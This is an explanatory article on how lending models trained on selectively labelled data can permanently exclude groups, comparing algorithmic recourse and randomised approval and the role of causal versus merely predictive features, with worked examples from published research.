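# Recourse or random approval for groups a model has excluded, and what causal features change

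## How a model shuts out a group, and two ways to let it back in

In machine learning, data have *selective labels* when a decision-maker finds out the true outcome only for the people it approved. A bank that turns down a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the same problem in courts and hospitals. A court can learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge released them, and a hospital gets a final diagnosis only for the patients it sent for testing.

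Organisations train each new model on the outcomes they have observed. If a model rejects everybody in a group, the next model has no new outcomes from that group to learn from, so a mistake about them can last as long as the system runs. Researchers have proposed two remedies. *Recourse* tells rejected people what they could change to get approved. *Randomised exploration* approves some of them by chance. Both let the organisation see outcomes it would otherwise have missed. Which remedy costs less may depend on whether the features in the model cause the outcome or are only correlated with it.

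### The loop

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes lending as a cycle of three steps, repeated in each period t = 1, 2, …, T.

1. **Fit.** The lender fits a model to its current dataset. The model turns an applicant's features x (income, debts, past loans) into an estimated probability of repayment, p̂(x).
2. **Predict.** The lender approves everyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold ρ, say one half, and rejects everyone else. The pool contains new applicants and also people who failed earlier and are trying again.
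3. **Collect.** The lender waits, sees which borrowers repay, and adds them to the dataset. It has the rejected applicants' features on file but no outcome to go with them.

Suppose an applicant has never borrowed and so has no credit history. The first model estimates a 0.3 chance of repayment, and the lender rejects the application. Without the loan, the applicant builds no history and applies again next period with the same features. By then, the lender has retrained the model on data that includes no one like this applicant.

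The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, calls adults without a credit record "credit invisible". Chien and colleagues put the number of such adults at about 26 million, a figure from a 2015 CFPB report. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explain that this was too high because the original data left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. The corrected figure for 2010 is 13.5 million, and by 2020 it had fallen to 7.0 million, or 2.7% of adults. Another 9.8% of adults in 2020 had a record too thin or too stale to yield a score, so about one adult in eight still had none.

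In Chien and colleagues' formal definition, a system *censors* people with features x from period t onwards if every model from t to T rejects them, so that without some intervention the lender never observes their outcomes. An *excluded group* is a set of people in that position. Each model decides from features alone, so it makes the same decision for any two applicants with identical features. Because the definition covers every period up to T, the end of the system's life, a lender can observe a long run of rejections, but strictly speaking nobody can confirm an exclusion while the system is still running.

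Under this definition, an exclusion can be correct or mistaken. Refusing people with no credit history makes financial sense for the lender if most of them would default, but not if most would repay. Because it has no data about the group, the lender can't tell which is true.

Many rejections are well founded. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and once approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way. The bad rate was presumably even higher among applicants Monedo would have rejected, since the random sample also included people it would have accepted. Still, about a third of the borrowers approved at random repaid their loans.

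At the other extreme, Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case in which every applicant would repay, yet the lender ends up refusing nine in ten. Of the applicants, 90% are type −1 and 10% are type +1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a ceiling B, and the lender approves anyone for whom θ times the type is at least zero. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best-fitting θ would be 0, and everyone would get a loan. But if it starts with any θ above 0, it turns away all the −1s, sees outcomes only for the +1s, who all repay, and refits to θ = B, as far from the right answer as the model allows. The example is somewhat contrived, since the model has no constant term and so can't express "everybody repays"; a more flexible model might avoid the problem. The example proves that retraining can make a lender's model badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often that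 happens.

### Four ways a group drops out

Chien and colleagues list four causes of exclusion but do not claim the list is complete. Most of their examples are small simulations in which 15% of applicants carry a marker, z = 1, that they cannot change. In the running case, z = 1 can stand for having no credit history, which is hard to change without first getting a loan.

*Unrepresentative data.* A lender often starts from the records it already has. For decades, American lenders refused loans in and around Black neighbourhoods, so many would-be borrowers there never had a repayment record. To imitate this, Chien and colleagues delete everyone with z = 1 who repaid from the starting data. Only defaulters remain in that group, so the first model gives the whole group low scores, and the lender rejects all of them for the entire run.

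*Uneven data quality* means that the data include the group, but the records about it are worse. Chien and colleagues give an example with 400 people in four equal blocks. In the table below, "steady income" stands in for their unnamed feature x. The lender's records are perfect for people with a credit history, but each repayment by someone without one has a 40% chance of being recorded as a default.

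| Steady income | Credit history | Repay, out of 100 | Repayments on record | Decision from true records | Decision from noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| No | No | 40 | 24 | Reject | Reject |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | 70 | 42 | Approve | Reject |

In the bottom row, 70 of the 100 people repay, and a lender with clean records approves them all. The noisy records list 40% of those repayments, or 28, as defaults. That leaves 42 repayments and 58 defaults, so the estimated repayment rate falls below one half and the lender rejects all 100 people. After that, it collects no outcomes from them, clean or noisy.

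*Changed approval thresholds.* A lender may tighten its approval rule in a recession or at a regulator's request, perhaps intending the change to be temporary. Chien and colleagues simulate this by adjusting the first model's constant term once, in the first period, which has the same effect as raising the approval threshold. The data from that period then contain too little about the z = 1 group, and every later model rejects the group, although overall approval rates stay about the same.

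*Shifting populations.* A feature can also stop meaning what it meant in the training data. Suppose a lender's model uses home ownership. The lender might stop collecting the information but leave the feature in the model, make disclosure optional, or find that a new law has made ownership slow and expensive to verify. Applicants who own homes then appear not to. The simulation lowers the average of one feature from 0 to −5 in the starting data for the z = 1 group only, and again the group gets no approvals for the whole run.

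### Why the lender does not notice

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person who repays higher than a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lender can compute the AUC only for people whose outcomes it has, which gives the *observed AUC*. Measuring the *true AUC* requires an unbiased sample of all applicants.

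In the simulation with unrepresentative data, the observed AUC was 0.811, compared with 0.795 for an otherwise identical system that started from a fair sample. The true AUCs were 0.660 and 0.756, respectively. A lender comparing the two systems on its own data would therefore have preferred the one that was wrongly rejecting 15% of its applicants. This is probably partly because the starting data contain no repayers from the excluded group, so every low score for someone in that group looks correct. Chien and colleagues find the same pattern for the other simulated causes.

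| Cause | Observed AUC, group excluded | Observed AUC, comparison system | True AUC, group excluded | True AUC, comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.660 | 0.756 |
| Noisy records | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| Changed threshold | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.638 | 0.756 |
| Shifted feature | 0.787 | 0.756 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

In the row for noisy records, the observed AUC is 0.5 regardless of which approved people repay, because the lender's model gives them all the same prediction and so can't rank them. The true AUCs follow from the counts in the earlier table. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the share of repayers it approves and the share of defaulters it rejects. Of the 400 people, 210 repay and 190 default. The clean rule approves 170 of the 210 repayers and rejects 160 of the 190 defaulters, which gives an AUC of 0.826. The noisy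 rule rejects every defaulter but approves only 100 repayers, which gives 0.738.

Chien and colleagues also computed several measures of how well a model's uncertainty estimates match its errors, but these did no better, differing little between the collected data and fresh samples. In their simulations, they also knew which group to check. In practice, the excluded group might be people under 35 without a credit card, or a less obvious combination of traits that nobody thinks to check.

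Monedo's random sample shows the gap at a real lender. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from accepted loans alone, then compared the estimates with its performance on the randomly approved loans. The estimates overstated the model's performance, with a typical error of about 0.12. They cut that error to about 0.01 by filling in the missing outcomes many times, using probabilities from an earlier model's scores, and averaging the results. This is a large improvement for a lender that wants one overall figure, but it helps an excluded group less, because if the earlier model was wrong about the group, the filled-in outcomes will be wrong in the same way.

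*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data contain everything that influenced the decision. Reweighting, for example, counts an approved person several times if similar people are scarce among the approved, so it can't correct for a group from which the lender has approved nobody.

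The lender also has only a weak incentive to look for good borrowers it has refused. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to improve its microlending decisions. The company could check the model against repayment data where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it would have approved someone an officer had refused, because there was no loan. Bad loans lose the lender money, while refusing a good borrower mainly hurts the borrower and leaves no record that they would have repaid.

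### Telling people what to change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that are within the person's power to alter. Finding it is an optimisation problem. For someone with features x whom the model f rejects, look for the action a that

minimises cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

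The first condition requires that the model approve the person after the change. The second limits the search to A(x), the set of changes this person can make. People cannot change their age at will, they can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and they can hold only a whole number of credit cards. In an invented example, Ustun and colleagues give a rejected applicant three options: go from five credit cards to three, cut current debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

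Sometimes the problem has no solution, and the person has no recourse. This can happen when a model uses even one feature that people cannot change and people can change the others only within limits. Our applicant may be unable to save enough to make up for the missing credit history.

The answer also holds only for the model that produced it. If the lender retrains the model while the applicant is paying off debt, the new model may still reject them even if they do what the old one required, which makes the recourse *invalid*. A lender can prevent this with a *recourse guarantee*, a promise to approve anyone who carries out the recommended change, whatever the current model predicts. *Learning through Recourse under Censoring*, a forerunner of the paper by Chien and colleagues, proposed a method for training models that satisfy such guarantees to earlier applicants.

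Recourse collects data indirectly. When an applicant with no credit history lowers a debt, gets the loan and repays it, the dataset gains a repayer with no credit history. With enough of these cases, the next model stops penalising the group. But the lender has observed the applicant after the change, at x + a, and must extrapolate to people still at x. If the recommended change is to acquire a credit history, the applicant leaves the excluded group before the lender learns anything about that group. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that recourse may fail to correct the model when it alters the feature that defines the group.

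### Approving some people at random

Randomised exploration lets the lender observe people as they are. In *uniform* exploration, the lender approves each rejected applicant with the same small probability α, which Chien and colleagues set at 0.01. Every applicant from an excluded group then has some chance of a loan, and the lender doesn't need to know in advance which group is excluded.

The *inverse-probability* form favours the applicants whom the model rates lowest, on the reasoning that they are the least likely to get in through ordinary retraining. Chien and colleagues describe a chance of approval inversely proportional to the predicted probability p̂. (The formula they print can exceed one, so it needs rescaling.) A version that works gives applicant i, for each place available, the chance

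(1/p̂ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (1/p̂ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all rejected applicants. With three of them, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, and the chances about 57%, 29% and 14%. Statisticians normally use the term "inverse probability weighting" for a correction they apply to data after collecting it. Here it governs who gets the money, and it steers loans towards people who, if the model happens to be right, are the most likely to default.

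### Features that cause repayment and features that only predict it

A *causal feature* is one whose change alters the true outcome. A *merely predictive feature* goes along with the outcome, but changing it leaves the outcome where it was. A small made-up graph, with arrows running from causes to effects, has both kinds:

```
existing debt ────► repayment ◄──── income
                                      │
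                                      ▼
                             retirement account
```

People with retirement accounts repay more often in this world because income produces both the account and the repayment. If the lender has no record of income, the account can serve as a *proxy* for it, and the model will predict quite well. Suppose the lender tells two rejected applicants how to raise their scores. One pays down debt and becomes more likely to repay. The other opens a retirement account with ten dollars in it. Both scores go up, but the second applicant is as risky as before. The first change is usually called *improvement* and the second *gaming*.

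A *structural causal model* adds an equation to such a graph for each variable. Here, the account depends on income and chance, and repayment depends on income, debt and chance. To work out what an action does, we set the variable to its new value, discard the equation that used to produce it, and recompute every variable downstream. Nothing is downstream of the account, but income has arrows to both the account and repayment, so a raise would change the account and the chance of repayment. Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, use this kind of model to follow a recommended change through to other features and the true outcome.

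Lenders do not usually choose features with any of this in mind. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that a feature can be important for prediction without a causal link to the outcome, so developers may as well give the model all the data they have. Monedo's 2,409 features included the screen resolution of the applicant's device and the number of clicks in the web session. These may well help predict default, but they are useless as advice to a rejected applicant.

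### What "cheaper" can mean

The obvious cost to the lender is bad loans. Chien and colleagues count approved people who repay separately from those who default, which is sensible because a remedy that approves more people will usually raise both numbers. Defaults also hurt borrowers. Someone who gets a loan by lottery and cannot repay it ends up with a damaged credit record, and may have taken the approval as a sign that they could afford the loan.

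Recourse requires effort from applicants. Ustun and colleagues measure it by how far a person has to move through the population's distribution of a feature, so climbing from the 40th to the 60th percentile of savings counts as more effort than climbing to the 45th. That is a reasonable convention, but it treats the same climb as equal effort for a person with two jobs and a person with rich parents. Chien and colleagues don't report total effort. Their simulated applicants all do what the lender recommends, and the closest measure of what they gain is *net improvement*, the average change in their true chance of repaying. If that is close to zero, their effort raised their scores but, on average, did little to change their chance of repaying.

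Repeated applications are a separate burden. Chien and colleagues count how many times people had to reapply before they were approved. Each attempt can mean another period without credit, which might last two years.

Time matters to the whole group as well, because one repaid loan does not correct a model. Chien and colleagues calculate that if a group makes up 1% of rejected applicants and a lender approves 1% of rejections at random, the lender would wait 100 periods to see a single outcome from that group. This assumes about 100 rejections per period. A lender that rejects 10,000 people per period would see one such outcome every period on average, so the same policy can be workable for a large bank but far too slow for a small credit union.

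The true AUC is the right measure of accuracy after the remedy has taken effect. It can stay low even when approvals have recovered, for instance if applicants have learned to game the features the model relies on. It is easy to compute in a simulation, but a real lender needs outcomes from a fair sample of everyone who applies, including people it would rather refuse. Monedo got such a sample by approving loans at random.

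## What theory says about acting on causes and on mere predictors

Research on recourse overlaps with *strategic classification*, the study of how people change their features in response to a model that evaluates them. The field originally assumed that these changes never affect a person's true outcome, so any response to a model could only be gaming. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption and divides features into causal, non-causal and unobserved ones, which allows for changes that improve the true outcome as well as gaming.

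### Improvement and gaming, defined

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a formal version of the distinction. They assume that a person with features x chooses the action a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the model's score minus the cost of the action. The improvement that a model f brings about is then

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

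The first term is a counterfactual, computed by applying each person's chosen action in the structural causal model. If I(f) is positive, the model incentivises improvement. Otherwise it incentivises gaming. This definition also applies the gaming label to a model that nobody responds to, although nobody is gaming it. Because I(f) is an average, it can be positive even when some people gamed the model. Net improvement, which later simulations measure, is the same kind of average.

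Whether an action improves an applicant depends on whether it causes the outcome the model predicts or is only a result of it. Suppose a software company's hiring model scores applicants higher for open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more will improve. But if people contribute more because they are already good engineers, extra contributions won't change an applicant's skill. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

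Miller and colleagues show that leaving non-causal features out of a model is an unreliable way for a lender to avoid gaming. In their example, a cause X produces the outcome Y, which produces Z, and the model uses only Z. People still improve if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone. School exams work roughly like this. A mark is an effect of knowledge, but for most students the easiest way to raise it is to learn the material.

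*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that people often can't set an observed feature directly. They change something the model does not record, which then changes the feature. A savings balance can go up because the applicant spends less, or because a cousin lent them $2,000 for the week of the application. The bank sees the same balance either way, but of the two, only the reduced spending makes repayment more likely. So calling the balance causal or non-causal is sometimes meaningless. That seems right for many features that lenders use, and advice to "raise your savings" leaves the applicant to choose the method.

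### Three kinds of recommendation

In the table, x is the applicant's current features and f is the model. Approval is f = 1, and repayment is Y = 1. The notation do(a) means that the applicant carries out action a, and Xᵖ and Yᵖ are their features and outcome afterwards. The probability t is chosen in advance.

| Recommendation | Find the cheapest | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | point x′ | f(x′) = 1 |
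| Causal recourse | action a | P(f(Xᵖ) = 1, given x and do(a)) ≥ t |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | action a | P(Yᵖ = 1, given x and do(a)) ≥ t |

A *counterfactual explanation* is the set of features nearest to a person's own that the model would accept. The method of Ustun and colleagues finds such explanations, with added limits on what people can change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this shows people which features they need but not how to get them. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank is $25,000 short. The nearest accepted points are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to the applicant's balance,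 which would be just enough for approval.

Ignoring such links can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team told to move its rice paddy uphill to increase the yield. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield may not change. They prove that, in general, making only the listed changes is guaranteed to bring a person to the recommended point only if the changed features don't affect other features.

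*Causal recourse* takes these links into account and looks for the easiest action that gets the person accepted, counting its knock-on effects, but its target is still the model's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. Both a counterfactual explanation and causal recourse could recommend cough drops, which get the visitor admitted without affecting the infection. *Improvement-focused causal recourse* targets the true outcome instead, so it would recommend vaccination.

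König and colleagues argue that requiring recourse to lead to acceptance as well as improvement is either redundant or harmful. If improvement already leads to acceptance, the extra requirement adds nothing. If it doesn't, the lender would be withholding a real and possibly easier way to improve because its model would still reject the applicant. They add that a lender that guarantees approval for a gaming action has made "a binding commitment to misclassification", while one that guarantees nothing may let applicants waste their effort. An action that improves the outcome avoids this choice, because any accurate model will predict the improvement.

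Improvement does not automatically mean approval, but König and colleagues prove a lower bound. Suppose that after an action the person's expected score equals their true chance of success, γ, and that the model approves scores above t. Scores above t are at most 1 and all others are at most t. If η is the chance of approval, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which rearranges to

η ≥ (γ − t) ÷ (1 − t).

When t = 0.5, the chance of approval is at least 90% if γ = 0.95, but the lower bound falls to zero if γ = 0.5.

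The method has two versions. One uses the full structural causal model to estimate the effect on the particular applicant. The other needs only the causal graph, and estimates the average effect among people who share the applicant's values for the features that the action doesn't change. The graph-only version also requires *causal sufficiency*, meaning that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. Lenders rarely have the full model or the graph, and learning the graph from data is hard.

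### One applicant

Suppose an applicant's true log-odds of repayment are x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. (Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and negative values mean a lower one.) The model computes the same sum and approves anyone at zero or above. The applicant has x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, which gives a score of −1.5 and an 18% chance of repaying, so they need another 1.5 points to be approved.

| Situation | Action | Score afterwards | Chance of repayment |
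|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ are separate causes | Raise x₁ by 1.5 | 0 | 50% |
| The model uses a non-causal stand-in for x₂ | Raise the stand-in by 1.5 | 0 | 18% |
| Raising x₁ also raises x₂ by half as much | Raise x₁ by 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Separate causes, with a 90% chance as the target | Raise x₁ by 3.7 | 2.2 | 90% |

The second row shows gaming. Causal recourse would still recommend it if the stand-in were easier to change than x₁, because the model approves the result.

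The third row is a simplified version of Karimi and colleagues' salary example. Under a counterfactual explanation that left out the effect of x₁ on x₂, the applicant would have to raise x₁ by 1.5 rather than 1. The extra 0.5 isn't needed for approval, but it would improve the applicant's chance of repaying, which would reach 68% as x₂ rose by 0.75. Causal recourse makes approval easier to get partly by requiring less improvement. If raising x₁ instead lowered x₂ by half as much, an applicant who raised x₁ by 1.5 would end up at −0.75. The lender would reject them again, although their chance of repaying would have risen to 32%.

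The last row shows that reaching a 90% chance of repayment takes about two and a half times as much change as reaching the approval line.

König and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2022 experiments, which used two small artificial datasets and two partly realistic ones, about programming skill and Covid screening. They ran each experiment ten times with 200 people. Wherever gaming the model was possible and easy, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led people to do that, and almost nobody improved. On the programming data, both methods recommended that every applicant polish their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which took more effort. On the dataset where every feature was a cause, causal recourse improved only about half the people, because it aimed for the 50% approval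 line. The researchers also tried other models fitted to the same data with similar accuracy. These tended to reject people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but accepted people who had truly improved about as often as before. The experiments assumed that the causal knowledge was correct.

### Why designing for improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that any general procedure for finding models that make people better borrowers must already contain causal knowledge. A lender therefore can't count on avoiding the causal question by trying out models until one works.

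Suppose a procedure takes a dataset's distribution and a description of how hard each action is, and either returns a model that incentivises improvement or reports that none exists. If we know which variables are directly linked, we can use this procedure to find which way the arrows point. To test the link between open-source contributions and skill, we treat skill as the outcome and specify that people can change their contributions without effort but can't change anything else. If contributions cause skill, a model that rewards the right level of contributions will raise skill, so the procedure must find one. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions can't affect skill, so the procedure must report that no such model exists. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph, which past data alone generally can't provide.

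The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. The assumption holds in a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails if, for example, a cause makes the effect more variable but leaves its average unchanged.

Miller and colleagues note that their theorem is not a hardness result, and experiments and expert judgement can still supply causal knowledge. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for any distribution and any costs, whereas a lender needs one good model for one market. A lender can suspect that paying off debt helps people repay a loan without running a graph-learning algorithm, but sorting Monedo's 2,409 features by hand would be much harder. Intuition can also be wrong in simple cases. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity,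 though one might expect it to.

### When retraining undoes the advice

Recourse can also become invalid because other people followed it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study a decision-maker who retrains on a mixture of original applicants and people who acted on a recommendation. They call recourse *performatively valid* if the best model for the mixture, whatever the proportions of the two groups, still accepts everyone whose features the old model accepted.

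This is guaranteed if, once you know someone's new features, knowing that they acted on a recommendation doesn't help you predict their outcome. Reapplicants then have the same likely outcomes as other people with the same features, so there is no reason for the new model to treat those features differently. König and colleagues show that, if there are no hidden common causes, this condition can fail in only two ways. Both involve *effects* of the outcome, meaning features that the outcome helps to produce.

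The more obvious one is a recommendation to change an effect. Some programs automatically add daily entries to a GitHub profile. If many applicants use them, activity stops indicating skill, and the retrained model ignores it. Applicants who followed the company's recommendation are then rejected again. König and colleagues work through the example of a psychiatric ward that decides each day whether a patient may go out, using a general risk score and a quick examination of the patient's mood. If patients learn to give better answers in the examination, a retrained model relies on the general score instead, and patients with an unfavourable score must stay inside again.

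The other problem can arise when the decision to recommend an action depended on an effect, even if the action itself is a real cause. König and colleagues construct an example in which half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant has a hidden level of autonomy, distributed evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. All applicants with a degree have active GitHub profiles, but among those without a degree, only the qualified do.

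A company that accepts anyone with at least an even chance of being qualified takes all the degree-holders, of whom 55% are qualified. It rejects only people who have neither a degree nor an active profile, and advises them to get a degree. But these people all have autonomy below 0.55, so a degree qualifies only the 18% of them with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55. On paper they now look identical to the original degree-holders. If these new degree-holders make up 20% of the new training data, the qualified share among people with a degree and an active profile falls to 43%. The new model then rejects everyone in that group, including those who had a degree from the start. By the same arithmetic, new degree-holders would need to make up just over 7% of the data to cause this.

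The only general remedy is to stop using effects in the model, which may make it much less accurate. König and colleagues also find two conditions under which acting only on causes is safe even if the model uses effects. One is that the hidden influences take new values, unrelated to the old ones, before the second decision, as the weather might for the psychiatric patient. (*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) lets hidden conditions after recourse depend on what they were before.) The other is that someone's features give the same information about the hidden influences before and after the action. Many standard models satisfy this, including linear ones with additive noise.

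König and colleagues ran experiments on five kinds of artificial data and one real dataset, on predicting first-year college grades. Each dataset had one cause and one effect of the predicted outcome, and they set the effort required so that changing the effect was more attractive. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse therefore always recommended changing the effect. After retraining on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed recommendations, acceptance among those people dropped by nearly 80% on the college data. Under the improvement-focused method, acceptance rates did not change on any dataset, even those outside the two safe conditions. The size of the drop depends on how attractive the researchers made gaming, so it does not estimate what would happen at a real college.

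Avasarala and colleagues deal with retraining by building people's responses into the design of the model. They consider a linear score w·x and an action a that changes the features by Gₓᵀa and the true outcome by G_yᵀa. The two matrices add up all the effects that travel through the causal graph. If the cost of an action is aᵀCa/κ, where a larger κ means cheaper actions, the recommended action is

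a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ Gₓ w.

This formula does not contain x, so every applicant gets the same advice. The designer shifts the data by the predicted response, refits the model, and repeats. Avasarala and colleagues prove that this process converges to a model that further retraining would not change, provided κ is small enough. The limit on κ gets tighter as the causal effects get stronger, and the theorem does not guarantee convergence if people respond too strongly. The method also needs both matrices as inputs, which is the knowledge that Miller and colleagues say any such method requires.

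### A lender that uses only causes

König and colleagues' theorem does not cover a proxy that shares a hidden cause with the outcome, such as a retirement account standing in for unrecorded income. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. A hidden variable U affects both repayment and a feature that predicts repayment without causing it, which they call *spurious*. Applicants will spend up to a budget δ to turn a rejection into an approval. The lender must decide whether to use the spurious feature.

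Their main theorem is that a lender using only causal features can sometimes reach zero error. In one of their examples, the causal feature x_c is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. People repay if x_c + 0.5U is at least zero. Everyone with x_c above zero repays, and nobody below −0.5 does. In between, repayment depends on U, which the lender can't see. If the lender approves only people with x_c ≥ 0 and nobody responds, it wrongly rejects one applicant in eight. But if applicants can raise x_c by 0.5 or more, everyone in the uncertain region moves up to zero, where they are certain to repay. The lender then makes no errors, because anyone who stays below zero would have defaulted.

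The rule stays optimal if applicants later become willing to make more effort, because that effort still goes into a real cause. A lender that rewarded the spurious feature would instead encourage some applicants to game it. But the rule does burden good borrowers, because half of the people in the uncertain region have U = 1 and would have repaid without changing anything.

The theorem requires that x_c and U fully determine repayment, and that enough effort can lift anyone out of the uncertain region. Few loans meet these conditions. For outcomes that involve chance, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result about cross-entropy, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. A model trained on causal features before people respond loses some accuracy by ignoring what the spurious feature reveals about U, but this loss has an upper limit. The relationship between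 the causes and repayment stays the same after people respond, so what the model learned still holds. A model that uses every feature may predict better at first, but its error can grow without limit once people start changing the spurious feature.

Simulations by Góis and colleagues show this trade-off. When the spurious feature was much easier to change than the causal one, the model that used it did far worse after people responded than the model restricted to causes. When the causal feature was easier to change, the model restricted to causes did only slightly worse. They got similar results using incomes and ages from a public credit dataset, with U and repayment generated by the researchers. However, the spurious feature in those tests was age, which applicants can change only by lying about it.

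Do applicants gain when a lender anticipates their responses? In the short run they lose, since the lender becomes stricter and approves fewer of them. Góis and colleagues then add a loss δ₂ for anyone who gets a loan and defaults. Applicants as a whole come out ahead only if

δ₂ > [extra effort + δ × (share who lose an approval)] ÷ (share who no longer default).

In an invented example, 20% of applicants switch from gaming to real improvement, 10% lose loans on which they would have defaulted, and 5% lose loans they would have repaid. If the extra effort averages 6% of the value of an approval, δ₂ must exceed (0.06 + 0.15) ÷ 0.30, or 70% of that value. This is easy to believe for a mortgage that ends in losing the house, but it may not hold for a small online loan.

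### How real improvement can still produce more errors

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compares a model's error rate with and without recourse in two extreme cases. In the *compliant* case, people who change their features become as likely to have a good outcome as people who already had those features. In the *defiant* case, their chance of a good outcome does not change. If the model was the best possible one before recourse, recourse raises the error rate in both cases.

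Our applicant's case shows why. Before recourse, the lender rejects someone with an 18% chance of repaying, so the decision is wrong 18% of the time. After a real improvement of 1.5 points, the lender approves someone with a 50% chance and is wrong half the time. If the applicant changed only the stand-in, the chance of repaying is still 18%, so the approval is wrong 82% of the time. The smallest change that flips a decision takes people to the approval line, where the model's predictions are least certain. Fokkema and colleagues calculate that, in an example with two overlapping bell-shaped groups, the error rate rises from about 0.1 to 0.31 if everyone complies and to 0.5 if everyone defies.

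Fokkema and colleagues also tested ten classifiers on real datasets with three ways of generating recommendations. On US census data, the error rates of five small neural networks rose from about 16% to between 25% and 38%. There were exceptions, such as a model built from boosted decision trees whose error fell from 15% to 5% with one of the three methods. No dataset records what happens to people after they follow such advice, so the researchers simulated the outcomes with a separate model, assuming that everyone followed it.

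These results are compatible with those of König and colleagues, which concern whether applicants who follow the advice get accepted, not how often the lender is wrong. Advising our applicant to raise x₁ by 1.5 can still lead to acceptance after retraining and also raise the error rate. Recourse can do good even when errors increase. The applicant's chance of repaying nearly tripled, which the error rate does not measure.

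The effect on the lender's errors depends largely on where people end up. Fokkema and colleagues assume that they stop at an approval line set at a 50% chance of repaying. With the 90% target, the lender would be wrong about our applicant only 10% of the time, down from 18%. An applicant who started with a 5% chance of repaying would still add to the errors, since rejecting them was wrong only 5% of the time. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan will want a line well above 50%, and people who stop there will usually repay.

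A lender that expects recourse can change its approval threshold. Fokkema and colleagues show that if applicants only game the model, the lender's best response is to raise the threshold just enough to cancel the effect. The same people get loans as before, and all the effort is wasted. If applicants become more likely to repay, raising the threshold can reduce errors. The same people still get loans, but some must first become safer borrowers. This is close to the strict causal rule of Góis and colleagues, and it has the same drawback for people who would have repaid anyway.

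### What changes for an excluded group

None of these theories accounts for selective labels. König and colleagues assume that the retraining data contain outcomes for all the original applicants, and Fokkema and colleagues assume that the model is already accurate about the people it rejects. The second assumption is false for a group the model has mistakenly excluded, and this can reverse the result.

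In the defiant case, Fokkema and colleagues show that the error rate changes by exactly the share of applicants who follow the advice and would default, minus the share who follow it and would repay. In Chien and colleagues' example with noisy records, the lender rejects 100 people with a steady income and no credit history, 70 of whom would repay. If all 100 gamed the model to get approved, the lender would make 30 mistakes about them instead of 70. Because gaming does not change whether they repay, the lender would also learn how often the group repays without any improvement, much as it would by approving people at random. But it would see them only with their altered features, so a retrained model might link repayment to those features rather than to the group. Recommending a real cause would lead more of the group to repay, but the lender would learn less about people who had not changed.

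Selective labels could also make König and colleagues' degree example worse. Once the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree and an active profile, a company that learns only from the people it hires sees no more outcomes for that group. If applicants then stopped taking the advice and the share of degree-holders who are qualified returned to 55%, the company would have no new data showing the change, and advice based on a genuine cause would have created an excluded group.

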